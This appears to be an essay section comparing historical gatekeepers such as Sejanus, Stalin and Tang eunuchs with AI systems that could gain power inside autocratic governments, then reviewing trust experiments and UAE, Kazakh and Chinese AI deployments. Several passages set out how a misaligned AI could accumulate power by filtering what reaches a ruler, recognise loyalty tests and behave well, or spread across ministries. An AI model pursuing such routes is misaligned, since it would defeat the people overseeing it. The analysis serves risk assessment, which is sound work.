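Neither Bhutto nor Allende was an autocrat, so these cases are imperfect evidence of how an autocrat would act. An autocrat might have had both generals watched more closely, or kept moving them between posts. But fear would also have given the generals more reason to act loyal, which both already did well.

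### Stalin the administrator

Stalin's colleagues underrated him for a different reason. Once Lenin fell ill, no one ranked high enough to simply dismiss Stalin, so the people who misjudged him were fellow leaders competing to succeed Lenin. Figes recounts in *Days of Reckoning* that in 1925 Leon Trotsky called Stalin "the outstanding mediocrity in the Party". Even Stalin's closest allies did not count intellect or charisma among his main virtues.

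The other Bolshevik leaders underrated Stalin's job. He became General Secretary of the Communist Party in April 1922, after being briefly disappointed not to get a prestigious ministry. The post let him prepare the agenda for meetings of the Politburo, the party's top committee, and appoint local party leaders, who then owed their careers to him. Meanwhile, the Bolsheviks were watching for a Bonaparte, a general who would hijack the revolution as Napoleon had in France. Trotsky, who had led the Red Army, fitted that description much better than a party administrator did, and he held back partly to avoid the comparison.

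Lenin did see a danger in Stalin. *Lenin's Succession*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, describes notes he dictated in December 1922, in which he attacked Stalin's "hastiness and administrative impulsiveness". In a postscript in January, he called Stalin too rude to be General Secretary and urged his removal. But Lenin was too ill to press for it, and he had also criticized Trotsky for excessive self-assurance. The Central Committee heard the notes only after Lenin's death and kept Stalin in the post.

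Trotsky also saw Stalin's progress, but still thought little of him. Figes suggests that this contempt came partly from wounded pride at Stalin's growing influence among ordinary party members. Trotsky probably underestimated him. *The Leader and the System* notes that the biographers Stephen Kotkin and Oleg Khlevniuk both reject the tradition of depicting Stalin as a mediocrity.

### Eunuchs, slave soldiers and foreign guards

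Rulers have also recruited whole groups because they seemed to have no ties. The generals in Shih's coalition of the weak were safe because of their compromising pasts, whereas eunuchs, slave soldiers and foreign guards were supposed to be safe because they came to court without a family or home district to support them.

In China's Tang dynasty (618–907), palace eunuchs important enough to have tombs with inscriptions also had families. They married and adopted sons as legal heirs, as Chinese eunuchs had been allowed to do since about the year 129. Many kept helping the families they were born into, and some married into military families. *Power emasculated* (Hoeckelmann, 2020) compares inscriptions excavated from these tombs with traditional histories and finds that the histories were badly wrong to describe such eunuchs as men cut off from their birth families who rose only by an emperor's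 favor. The 72 known epitaphs of Tang eunuchs and 21 of their wives and daughters name more than 250 members of eunuch families.

From the late eighth century, the eunuchs controlled the palace, the army in the capital and parts of the civil government. Their power rested mainly on four posts: two commands of the palace army and two secretaryships. Some eunuchs passed a post on to an adopted son. The court also sent eunuchs to the provinces to watch the generals and report to the emperor, but they used those postings to form alliances with the military families they were supposed to monitor.

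By this time the emperors were aware of the danger. In 835 Emperor Wenzong had one leading eunuch poisoned and then tried to have the rest slaughtered, but the attempt failed and left the eunuchs stronger. In 900 Liu Jishu, a eunuch who commanded part of the palace army, deposed Emperor Zhaozong. He could hardly take the throne himself, so he put the emperor's son on it, and he was killed in a countercoup within months. In 903 a provincial warlord, Zhu Wen, had all but 30 of several thousand eunuchs killed. He ended the dynasty four years later and made himself emperor.

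The emperors had trusted eunuchs because they supposedly had no families or allies, but this was true at best on the day a boy entered the palace. Eunuchs acquired both afterwards, largely through the offices the emperors gave them.

Slave soldiers failed in another way. The Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who ruled from 1240 to 1249, built up regiments of mamluks, slaves bought abroad and trained as soldiers. They had no relatives in Egypt and owed everything to the man who had bought them. They served al-Salih well, but he had kept his son and heir, Turanshah, away from Egyptian politics. When Turanshah became sultan, the mamluks owed him nothing. They killed him in May 1250, less than six months into his reign, and took power.

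The mamluks who became sultans kept buying slave soldiers, although they knew from their own rise what such soldiers could do. Several tried to found dynasties, but the throne often went to another powerful mamluk instead of a son. Their continued purchases suggest that a ruler may knowingly keep using a dangerous kind of servant because every alternative looks worse.

Foreign guards have a better record. From the late tenth century the Byzantine emperors employed the Varangian Guard, made up of Scandinavians and later also Englishmen. No Varangian became emperor. Rulers still hire foreigners for protection. Bahrain has staffed its police mostly with Pakistanis, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American security contractor's company to raise a foreign battalion that could put down revolts.

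The mamluks were foreigners too, so foreign birth can't explain the difference. The difference more likely came from what else each group controlled. The Varangians guarded an emperor who had other armies and his own civil service, while the mamluks were the core of the sultan's army and the eunuchs controlled both soldiers and the emperor's paperwork.

### Sejanus and the emperor's letters

Lucius Aelius Sejanus, a well-known gatekeeper in ancient history, had the markers of a rival. He commanded the Praetorian Guard under the Roman emperor Tiberius. Tacitus, in *The Annals*, describes how he gathered the guard's scattered units into one camp, got to know the soldiers by name and chose their officers himself. He also found offices and provinces for his supporters. Tiberius praised him in the Senate as the partner in his work and allowed others to honor statues of him.

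The emperor's son Drusus complained constantly about the camp, the soldiers and the statues. He died in 23. Eight years later, two members of the household confessed under torture that Sejanus had arranged to poison him.

In AD 25 Sejanus asked to marry Drusus's widow, which would have brought him into the imperial family. Tiberius put him off, warning that leading men were already saying Sejanus had risen far above his rank, but also promised him further favors. Tiberius still trusted Sejanus, although he had noticed the significance of a tie to his family and knew the gossip.

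Tacitus says that this reply alarmed Sejanus, who began trying to persuade Tiberius to leave Rome. Away from the city, Sejanus would control who saw the emperor, and most letters would pass through his hands because soldiers carried them. He would also be rid of the crowds who called at his house every day. He gave up this marker of power on purpose, because the crowds made people envious and he could do without them if he had more actual power.

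As Tiberius travelled south from Rome in AD 26, rocks fell on a dinner party in a seaside cave, and soldiers found Sejanus on his hands and knees, shielding the emperor with his body. Champlin (2012), in *Seianus Augustus*, writes that Tiberius trusted him absolutely from then on. Until the last year of his life, Sejanus held no official power and was in effect the private agent of Tiberius, who had moved to the island of Capri. As a result, according to Cassius Dio in *Roman History, 58*, the emperor's companions told Sejanus everything Tiberius said or did, but nobody told Tiberius what Sejanus was doing.

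It is uncertain how Tiberius found out. According to Josephus (*The Antiquities of the Jews*, 18.182), the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia discovered a plot, set out all the details in a letter and sent it to Capri with her most trusted servant. This story of a warning that got around a gatekeeper is probably untrue. Nicols argues in *Antonia and Sejanus* (1975) that it is a later invention. Josephus probably got it through the family of the Jewish king Agrippa, a friend of Antonia who was in Palestine at the time, and it flattered people who were powerful under later emperors. Cassius Dio leaves the letter out of his full account of Sejanus's fall and mentions it only much later, in an anecdote about the good memory of Antonia's secretary.

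Tiberius claimed that he had acted because Sejanus was persecuting the children of Tiberius's nephew Germanicus. Champlin agrees with earlier scholarship that there is no good evidence that Sejanus conspired, and warns that the outcome has thoroughly distorted the ancient accounts. This famous gatekeeper may therefore have been no threat, or may have taken over much of the ruler's work without planning to take the throne.

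Cassius Dio gives more detail on how Tiberius got rid of Sejanus. The emperor was afraid to act openly because Sejanus had won over the guard. He made Sejanus consul and called him "My Sejanus" in letters to the Senate. Then, to learn what people really thought, he sent contradictory messages. He wrote sometimes that he was dying and sometimes that he was perfectly well, and he praised Sejanus in some messages and denounced him in others. He took courage when he heard that people had begun to avoid Sejanus.

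Tiberius secretly gave command of the guard to another officer, Macro, who entered Rome by night, pretending to be there on other business. Macro confided in only one of the two consuls, because the other was on Sejanus's side. Macro told Sejanus he was bringing him a great new honor, sent the guardsmen back to their camp with a promise of rewards, and posted the city's night watch in their place. The consul then read out a long, rambling letter from Tiberius that ended by asking for Sejanus to be put under guard, and Sejanus was dead by the end of the day.

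Tiberius could do this because he still had a messenger, a substitute commander and an armed force that Sejanus did not control. A ruler whose orders, appointments and police rosters all ran through one AI system would have none of these.

### How many harmless-looking aides stayed harmless

All these people are in the history books because they became powerful or took over, so they can't show how often a harmless-looking subordinate becomes a threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rulers employ 1,000 aides who look harmless and 200 who have large followings, and that 2 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second try to seize power. That gives 20 usurpers who had looked harmless and 30 who hadn't. The share of usurpers who had looked harmless is:

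20 / (20 + 30) = 40 percent

A ruler who appointed only harmless-looking aides would have been right 98 percent of the time. A historian of usurpers might still conclude that markers are useless, because that historian would find many usurpers whom rulers had not suspected.

Even these stories include some of the missing people, the subordinates who stayed obedient. Tikka Khan, Zia's predecessor, was Bhutto's trusted and compliant army chief for four years. Mao's disgraced generals obeyed him until he died. Most eunuchs presumably swept courtyards and carried messages all their lives.

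A base rate would require a count of everyone whom rulers appointed because they seemed safe. The closest evidence is in *Determinants of political purges in autocracies* (Wong and Chan, 2020), which uses biographies of the men who served the founding emperors of seven Chinese dynasties. These emperors were more likely to execute commanders, especially those who had earned their military reputation before the dynasty began, but less likely to execute officers who had fought in more battles. The emperors' blood relatives were more likely to lose their titles. Purges became more frequent toward the end of an emperor's life, which Wong and Chan interpret as a sign that he was worried about his heir. Al-Salih's mamluks killed his heir, which suggests that this worry was reasonable.

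This is good evidence that emperors watched for military standing and royal blood. It doesn't show whether they were right to do so, because an executed commander could not later prove his loyalty. It also doesn't show how many of the men they left alone later rebelled.

Murder rates among rulers are a cruder check. *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World* compares how often rulers were murdered in China and in Europe, and finds that after about 700 the two rates converged and fell together, to almost zero by 1800. China's courts relied on eunuchs far more than most European courts did, so one might expect a gap if eunuchs had made palaces much deadlier or much safer. But the figures don't show who the killers were, and they leave out emperors who lost power without being killed.

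The cases therefore show only that someone without a following can be dangerous. It may well still be true of human beings that such people are usually safer.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Stalin set the agenda and chose officials, Sejanus decided what reached the emperor, and the Tang eunuchs handled state secrets. An AI system could do all of this, and none of it requires followers at the start. People seek out whoever controls access. In Rome, senators flattered even Sejanus's doorkeepers. Officials whose budgets depended on an AI system's recommendations would likewise soon learn to write whatever it rated highly.

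Checking appointees when they are chosen would do little to guard against power they gain from the job. Zia had no prestige when Bhutto chose him, and the eunuchs had no heirs when they entered the palace. Their rulers would have had to check again later to see what they had gained.

The generals are a weaker comparison for an AI system. Soldiers obeyed Zia and Pinochet because armies train people to obey their commander, and an AI system has no rank. Officials would follow its instructions because they believed the instructions came from the ruler. The system would then need a ruler to govern through, as the eunuchs needed an emperor.

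These men also needed allies, any of whom might have exposed them. Junior officers pressed Zia to act, the navy prepared Pinochet's coup, and the eunuchs had their adopted sons. Digital praetorians face the same risk, but a misaligned system might need no accomplices.

An AI system has no body to seize, whereas Rome's magistrates could lead Sejanus off to prison and Zhu Wen could have the eunuchs rounded up.

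An AI system is easier to test for disloyalty than a courtier because it can be copied. Tiberius had to test Sejanus with a few contradictory letters over several months, and every letter risked alarming him. A ruler's technicians could give a copy of an AI system thousands of such letters in an afternoon, without the original receiving any. The copy might recognize the test and behave well, as Sejanus might have if he had understood the letters. But the technicians would run the test only if someone already considered the system a possible rival.

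## Whether suspicion of people carries over to machines

A very suspicious ruler might order such a test out of habit, without evidence against the system. But someone who distrusts people does not necessarily distrust machines. Economists and psychologists have studied parts of this question in experiments with students, online workers and psychiatric patients, but not with rulers.

### What betrayal costs

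People seem to mind losing to betrayal more than losing to bad luck. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tested this on 145 people in the Boston area. The first player in each game chose between a sure $10 and a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. In one version, a second player decided the gamble's outcome and would get $15 for giving the first player $15, but $22 for leaving the first player with $8. In another version, the payoffs were unchanged, but a draw from an urn decided the outcome.

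The researchers asked the first players how high the chance of getting $15 would have to be for them to take the gamble instead of a certain $10. This figure is called the minimum acceptable probability. The researchers then revealed the true chance, about 29 percent, which was the share of second players who had chosen to behave well. Players who had named that figure or a lower one got the gamble, and everyone else got $10. Players had no reason to misstate their figure, because doing so could only get them the option they liked less. The figure also doesn't depend on how honest a player believes strangers to be, because players named the chance they would require, not the chance they expected.

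A player who cares only about average winnings breaks even when 15p + 8(1 − p) = 10, so p is 2/7, or about 29 percent. Players demanded 32 percent on average with the urn and 54 percent with a person. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the gap of 22 percentage points to betrayal aversion, a dislike of being betrayed that goes beyond the lost money.

The gap implies a rough price for betrayal. Let $8 be worth 0 and $15 be worth 1. The sure $10 is then worth 0.32, because that is the chance at which the urn players would accept the gamble. If betrayal adds a loss of b, the players who faced a person were indifferent when:

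0.54 × 1 − 0.46 × b = 0.32

This gives b ≈ 0.48, so for these players the feeling of betrayal was about half as bad as getting the bad outcome instead of the good one.

*Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) added participants from Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey to the original Americans, for a total of 833. The average gap was 15 points. It was largest in Oman (25 points), followed by the United States (22), Turkey (16), Switzerland (11), China (9) and Brazil (8). The gaps in China and Brazil were not statistically significant, but the samples were small. In China, only 42 people played the version with a human partner, and half of them were second players. Living under an autocrat has no obvious effect here, since the gap was largest in Oman, a sultanate, and among the smallest in China, a one-party state.

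*What you don't know won't hurt you* points out that other factors, such as loss aversion, could have contributed to the differences in earlier experiments.

Bohnet and colleagues suggest that political leaders would rather run a 1 percent risk of dying in an accident than a 0.8 percent risk of being killed by a subordinate. They did not test any leaders. But if they are right and a ruler thinks of an AI system's failures as accidents, the ruler might prefer the system to a minister who was somewhat safer.

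### Advisers made of software

A ruler who relies on an AI system is in the first player's position, so it matters whether the system seems more like the second player or the urn. In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, 2025), people played a trust game with either a human or a machine that copied human choices with the same probabilities. Players trusted the humans less, even after the researchers accounted for the players' beliefs about how others would behave and their attitudes to unknown odds. Facial-expression software also detected more anger toward the human partners.

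*A Jagged Little Pill* (Kormylo, 2023) describes an experiment that is closer to the case of a ruler with an adviser. In it, 275 online workers invested in a simulated market for 40 rounds, and in each round they could decide for themselves or follow an adviser. Some were advised by an MBA student they had met on a video call and others by an algorithm, but the same formula generated all the advice.

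After ten rounds, some players read a warning that the adviser would occasionally invest too much on purpose. Others read that it would occasionally make accidental errors, and the rest got no warning. The table shows how often players followed the adviser in the remaining 30 rounds.

| Warning | Human adviser | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 percent | 41 percent |
| Accidental errors | 45 percent | 49 percent |
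| Deliberate over-investment | 29 percent | 46 percent |

The warning about deliberate misconduct put players off the human adviser but not the algorithm. Players with a human adviser earned about $2 less after this warning, out of roughly $10, because the adviser was better at investing than they were. A second experiment, with 123 students and a different human adviser, produced a similar pattern, though the drop for the human adviser was only marginally significant. The published version, *Till Tech Do Us Part*, concludes that people show no betrayal aversion toward algorithmic experts.

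Players seemed wary of the algorithm at first and used it less in the rounds just after the warning, but they returned to it within about ten rounds. Players with a human adviser continued to avoid that adviser. Harari believes that AI lacks only the trust of people at the top, and the players' trust recovered quickly with ordinary use. Official warnings about AI seizing control could lose their effect on a ruler in the same way.

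But the players ignored the algorithm in more than half of the rounds, although in a trial run it had earned 65 percent more than people did on their own. The betrayal was also mild, since it didn't lower the returns that players could expect. And they had met the student face to face, whereas the algorithm was a graphic on a screen. An AI adviser that chatted with a ruler every evening might seem more like a person, and its betrayal might hurt more.

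Kormylo mentions another possible exception. Earlier research found that people can feel betrayed by objects, but it covered only products meant to keep them physically safe. A ruler might therefore be more sensitive to betrayal by a system that guards the palace than by one that drafts the budget.

### When people expect an AI to be selfish

A much larger experiment found less trust in AI than in humans. According to i-HLS's *Study*, more than 3,500 people played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game online. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that in all five games, players cooperated and trusted less when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for the other person. They expected it to be less fair than a human and became defensive early on.

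Some of the differences were tiny. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), apparently an earlier report of the same experiment, describes a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer. The lowest offer that players would accept rose only from 4.12 to 4.17 when it came from the AI. Players who didn't know whether they faced a human or an AI did no worse than those who knew they faced a human. The distrust depended on knowing that an AI was involved, and a ruler who reads a briefing signed by a minister may not know whether an AI wrote it.

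These results are compatible with the experiments on betrayal because the two measure different things. The minimum acceptable probability shows what odds people demand, while the ChatGPT players expected bad odds. Suppose a ruler matches the Boston averages and demands a 54 percent chance of good service from a minister but only 32 percent from a machine. The ruler would reject a minister with a 50 percent chance and accept a machine with a 40 percent chance, but would also reject the machine if they thought its chance was only 25 percent.

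So even if rulers are more forgiving of machines, they could still distrust an AI system they believed to be selfish. The ChatGPT players held that belief about a partner in a game, where people naturally think about what the other side wants, but a ruler may never ask what a system for sorting reports wants.

Making an AI system more humanlike has no consistent effect on trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025), people in several countries could send points to an AI, which received three times as many and decided how many to return. The researchers told them the AI's goal was to maximize its own points. People saw the more humanlike designs as more human, but the effects on trust differed between countries. A ruler who came to see an AI adviser as a sort of person might fear betrayal more, or might grow fond of it.

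### Two theories of paranoia

Betrayal aversion is common among ordinary people, but the suspicion people associate with dictators is usually closer to paranoia, the belief that others intend harm. Psychologists disagree about what causes paranoia, and the two main theories suggest different reactions to a machine.

In *An evolutionary perspective on paranoia* (2019), Nichola Raihani and Vaughan Bell argue that paranoia evolved to deal with hostile groups. Where coalitions compete, people benefit from mental mechanisms that detect and avoid social threats. *Sharing conspiracy theories and staying in power* explains that such mechanisms would produce many false alarms because missing a real conspiracy can be fatal and usually does more harm than imagining one.

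Some experiments fit this theory. Saalfeld, Ramadan and colleagues (2018) found that social threat increased paranoid thinking (*Experimentally induced social threat increases paranoid thinking*). *Paranoia and conspiracy* reports that people in a trust game suspected more harmful intent when the group they faced was more cohesive.

If the theory is right, a paranoid ruler should worry much more about engineers who meet after work than about the program they maintain. A single AI adviser does not look like a coalition, but hundreds of identical AI agents might, since they would be about as cohesive as a group can be. The ruler would first have to think of them as a group, though, and not as one piece of software.

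*Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating* (Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2020) argues instead that paranoia reflects a general difficulty in learning from uncertain events. In the study, 32 people in a laboratory and 307 online chose repeatedly among three decks of cards. In the laboratory version, the decks at first had a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance of winning points. Once a player had settled on the best deck, the odds switched among the decks without warning. Halfway through, the odds also changed to 80, 40 and 20 percent, which made the best deck harder to identify.

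The online players who scored high on paranoia abandoned a deck right after a win about 12 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the others. Reed and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of learning to the choices, and the results suggested that paranoid players expected the game to keep changing and took ordinary bad luck as a sign that it had. These differences were clearest when the hidden odds went from easy to hard. Rats given methamphetamine, a drug that can make people paranoid, showed a similar pattern in a comparable task.

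Later experiments support a link between paranoia and learning in general. *Paranoia and belief updating during a crisis* compared the card game with one in which players chose among collaborators, and the more paranoid players switched too often in both. *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia* tested 693 people on a social and a non-social task and connected paranoia with a general uncertainty about the world that takes longer to resolve. *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents* also found that more paranoid people switched too often.

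On this second theory, a paranoid ruler would also be uneasy with an AI system, but a harmless system would provoke the same reaction as a misaligned one, so the ruler's suspicion would be almost no evidence of danger. The ruler might replace a system after a run of good advice, or treat a routine error as proof that someone had altered it. Constant replacement might still protect the ruler by accident, much as deliberately rotating systems would.

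The ruler might also blame a person for what the machine did. Reed and colleagues cite research in which people who faced unpredictable events attributed them to powerful enemies, even ones with no obvious connection to the events. They suggest that having a definite persecutor makes the world feel less random. An AI system that behaved oddly for reasons nobody understood could therefore make a ruler more suspicious of the interior minister, for example.

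Both theories can be partly true. A general problem with learning could make a ruler suspicious, and an evolved alertness to coalitions could direct that suspicion at people. Reed and colleagues admit that even the card game may have had a social element, since players might have been trying to guess what the experimenters were up to.

Another experiment weakens the idea that an AI system's lack of ambition would protect it from suspicion. *Paranoid thinking and perceived competitive intention* used a game in which one player, whose role is called the dictator, divides money with another. More paranoid participants suspected the dictator of wanting to harm them even when doing so would cost the dictator money and had no rational purpose. Someone that suspicious doesn't need to see a motive, so a ruler like this might suspect even an AI system with no ambition, provided that the ruler thought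 it could have intentions at all.

### Machines that can refuse

People may find a machine more threatening if it can refuse to obey. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can We Control It?*, showed participants a video of robots. Those who believed the robots could disregard human commands saw robots as a greater threat to jobs, safety and what makes humans distinctive, and were more opposed to research on robots.

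That reaction was to robots in a video, and a ruler may not react the same way to an AI adviser after using it for years. The reaction also depends on people knowing that the machine can refuse orders. A system that influenced decisions by choosing what to report would never have to refuse one, so it could gain considerable power without causing this alarm.

People will also give up some control if they get enough in return. In three experiments with 841 participants, Schaap varied how much say people kept over a financial or romantic decision and how much they gained by delegating it to a human or an algorithm. Schaap found little evidence that people avoid algorithms by default. Both control and benefits mattered, and their relative importance depended on the context. A ruler might insist on personal control of the army but leave tax collection to a system that raised more money.

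### How far rulers resemble the participants

A ruler who trusts the wrong partner may lose everything, rather than the few dollars a student would lose. A ruler may also work with the same system for a decade, while the student usually deals with a stranger once. These differences make it unwise to apply the percentages to rulers, though the direction of the effects might still carry over.

Autocrats are probably more suspicious than most people, because suspicion helps them survive and power gives them more to lose. *Conspiracy mentality, subclinical paranoia, and political conservatism are associated with perceived status* cites research in which people who placed themselves at the very top or bottom of society reported more paranoia than those in the middle. But the people at the top of that scale were ordinary citizens, who don't face the threat of a coup.

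Greater suspicion could make an AI system more attractive to a ruler or less. Suppose that betrayal hurts a ruler about four times as much as it hurt the players in Boston, so that b is 2 instead of 0.48, and that the ruler is otherwise like them. The chance of good behavior that the ruler would demand from a person is:

(0.32 + 2) / (1 + 2) ≈ 77 percent

The ruler would still require only a 32 percent chance of a good outcome from an urn, or from a machine that seemed like one. If autocrats differ from other people in having a strong aversion to betrayal, the most suspicious rulers would be the most tempted to replace people with software. But if they have the general distrust that Reed and colleagues describe, they would be unable to settle on any adviser, human or not.

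A ruler is also more exposed to flattery than Kormylo's players were. The players saw their true returns after every round, so they had some reason for going back to the algorithm. A ruler who favors an AI system will hear about its successes from officials who know this, so the ruler's trust could grow as quickly with bad advice as with good.

A ruler who has learned to discount praise might discount the system's agreement as well, but might also value the system as a source outside the court. *Paranoid beliefs and conspiracy mentality are associated with different forms of mistrust* surveyed people in three countries and found that more paranoid people put more trust in informal sources of information. The researchers suggest that such people may rely on personal sources because contact with others makes them anxious. A ruler who consulted an AI system alone could easily come to regard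 it as that kind of source.

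## How autocratic governments have treated AI systems so far

Autocratic governments have now used AI systems for long enough to provide some evidence of how rulers treat them, which experiments on students can't settle. A government that saw an AI system as a rival would restrict it because of what the system itself might do with its power. Restrictions meant to control its makers or users, or to prevent ordinary malfunctions, are weaker evidence that the government sees it as a rival, even if they look the same from outside.

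### AI in the cabinet and the boardroom

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a national AI system would be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*. The system would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies.

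In September 2026 the UAE cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, a group of 32 specialized AI advisers. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026) reports that the advisers estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal before the cabinet and make recommendations. They will also help ministers follow up on decisions, 24 hours a day. At the same meeting the cabinet approved a system that uses AI agents to help issue its decisions.

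The advisers have no formal power to decide anything. In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), a member of the country's National Experts Program stresses that AI would not replace ministers' judgment or accountability. But Stalin's career shows that preparing a committee's business can bring more power than the other members expect. A busy minister might read the recommendation and skip the analysis. The best measure of the system's power would be how often ministers reject its advice, but the government's announcements don't include that figure.

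When Sheikh Mohammed announced in April 2026 that AI agents would take over half of the UAE's federal operations within two years, he wrote that AI "is no longer a tool" and would become the government's "executive partner", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). The first four agents were more modest. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes one that checks data for tax audits, one that helps purchasing staff, one that finds information for customer service workers, and one that manages IT services.

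The official wording has also softened. The April plan promised "autonomous execution and decision-making" across half of government. The strategy the cabinet approved on November 25 aims for working methods "supported by Agentic AI", according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The newer wording could describe an official who asks an AI agent for a first draft.

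The government describes its agents as good servants. In WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026), the minister leading the project compares an agent to an extra team member who carries out tasks "exactly the way you want them done". He was opening a retreat for more than 400 officials, so he had little reason to mention doubts.

The president has put his brother, Sheikh Mansour, in charge of the project. Mansour also heads the Presidential Court, which plans to move 75 percent of its own services to AI agents within two years, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. The choice suggests that the president thinks the project is important enough to keep in the family, but not that he fears the software, which would soon do much of the work in an office very close to him.

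Kazakhstan went further and gave an AI system a vote. Its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, controls the country's most important oil, gas, transport and energy companies. In October 2025 the fund presented a system called SKAI to President Tokayev as a "digital independent member" of its board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) says SKAI analyzes documents including the fund's rules and the board's decisions since 2008.

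By early January 2026 SKAI had taken part in six meetings, each with three to seven agenda items, so it had cast between 18 and 42 votes. One of the fund's directors told reporters that SKAI, like the human members, had voted for practically everything, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). Few if any of its votes can have changed an outcome, though the opinion it gives on each item might have influenced the other members. The votes are also weak evidence about SKAI itself, since a harmless system and one waiting for a better opportunity could both have voted yes.

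The fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, wanted AI to do much more, and told the government in January 2026 that within two years it would play a part in 70 percent of management decisions, according to Kazakhstan Today (2026). In November the security service detained him on suspicion of corruption, and by December 1 he had a successor, according to Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026). The security service withheld the details of the case, Interfax (2026) reports, so it is unclear whether SKAI had voted on anything under investigation.

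The Russian minister's 2025 claim that AI could replace half of the country's officials is weaker evidence, because it was a forecast and gave no AI system any authority. It does suggest that the minister saw no political danger in publicly discussing handing that much of the state's work to software.

Some security agencies already trust AI systems with more sensitive work. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems from democracies and autocracies, including China's policing system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, and Russia's facial recognition system, Sfera. It found that centralized systems run by security and military bodies often face no formal oversight. Even where the rules require human oversight, the system's users may not carry it out. This supports the view that an AI system would go unwatched, but the paper had to rely on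 public documents about partly secret systems, and a security service could be testing its software without telling anyone.

None of the governments in these cases punished or removed the AI system. The systems mostly had the same limits as a junior employee, who may advise or carry out tasks while someone else takes responsibility.

### Forbidden speech

Governments have acted more quickly when an AI system told the public something they disliked. In 2017 the Chinese internet company Tencent withdrew two chatbots from its messaging service QQ. BabyQ had answered "no" when a user asked whether it loved the Communist Party, and Microsoft's XiaoBing had told users that its "China dream" was to go to America. Tencent pointed out that outside companies had supplied the chatbots. Reporters who later tried BabyQ on its developer's website found that it avoided political questions, so the developer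 had probably changed it. There were no reports that anyone had been arrested.

China now regulates recommendation algorithms before they cause trouble. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes a national registry, in force since March 2022, for those that can affect "public opinion" or "social mobilization". Major platforms have to file details of these algorithms and update the filings when the systems change. The state is therefore already concerned with whether software could move crowds, much as rulers are with a popular general. But it requires the information from the company, and it worries mainly about what the crowds might do.

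Further rules for chatbots took effect in August 2023. Chatbots' output must reflect "core socialist values" and may not incite people to overthrow the state. A company that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain the model and report the problem to regulators. The company can also suspend the account of a user who is breaking the law with the chatbot, but it carries most of the legal responsibility itself.

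These rules cover services offered to the public. A homework chatbot for schoolchildren may therefore face more political checks than a program that summarizes reports for a minister, although the second could harm the ruler far more.

Turkey took narrower action against Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X. Turkey is a borderline case here because President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan still faces contested elections. In July 2025 Grok produced vulgar insults about Erdoğan and about Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation, and a court ordered certain posts blocked. The insults had no human author to put on trial, but the court otherwise treated them much as it would have treated insults from a person.

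Censorship of this kind could make a dangerous system harder to recognize. Once a developer has trained a model to praise the leadership and avoid awkward subjects, the model's praise is no more evidence of loyalty than applause from frightened citizens. A government could strictly control what its AI systems say and still not know what they would do with the power to appoint officials.

### Foreign channels

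Autocratic governments that restrict foreign models treat AI as a danger to the state, but mainly because of the governments and companies behind it. Both suppliers and governments have limited access. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia when it launched in 2022, and China's 2023 rules allowed regulators to have foreign chatbot services blocked if they broke Chinese law. Such a block punishes both the supplier and the Chinese users who lose access.

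While Putin wants to replace foreign models with Russian ones, Kazakhstan and the UAE try to control where a system runs. SKAI runs on the fund's own servers, with no connection to the open internet, according to BAQ.KZ. Its underlying language model belongs to Kazakhstan's AI ministry. In November 2026 the UAE approved FedAI, a "sovereign" platform on which federal bodies can build and run AI agents. The government wants at least 90 percent of its agent systems to run inside its own secure infrastructure.

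Two days later, the government announced 17 partners for FedAI, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*). Running the agents inside the UAE should protect the government's data and might soften the effect of another cutoff like the one in June, but the country would still depend on foreign companies for some of the technology.

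Measures against foreign spies can also restrain a misaligned AI system by accident. Without internet access, the system would find it harder to copy itself abroad or get outside help, but it could still do a lot of damage inside the government. FedAI has a single gateway and lets federal bodies share their AI tools, so a flawed agent could spread from one ministry to many others with their approval.

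### The officials who switched off Zero Trust

China's Zero Trust was the AI system that met the most determined resistance, which came from officials it could expose. Chen (2019) reports in the South China Morning Post article *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's discipline inspectors developed the system together. It searched government databases for signs such as a sudden rise in an official's savings, or a new car or a bid for a public contract in the name of a relative or friend. It then calculated the chance of corruption and alerted the authorities if the result passed a set level. It could also call up satellite images to check whether a village had spent its road money on a road.

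The system had caught roughly 8,700 officials since 2012. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Human inspectors made the final decisions, partly because the system was bad at explaining how it had reached its conclusions.

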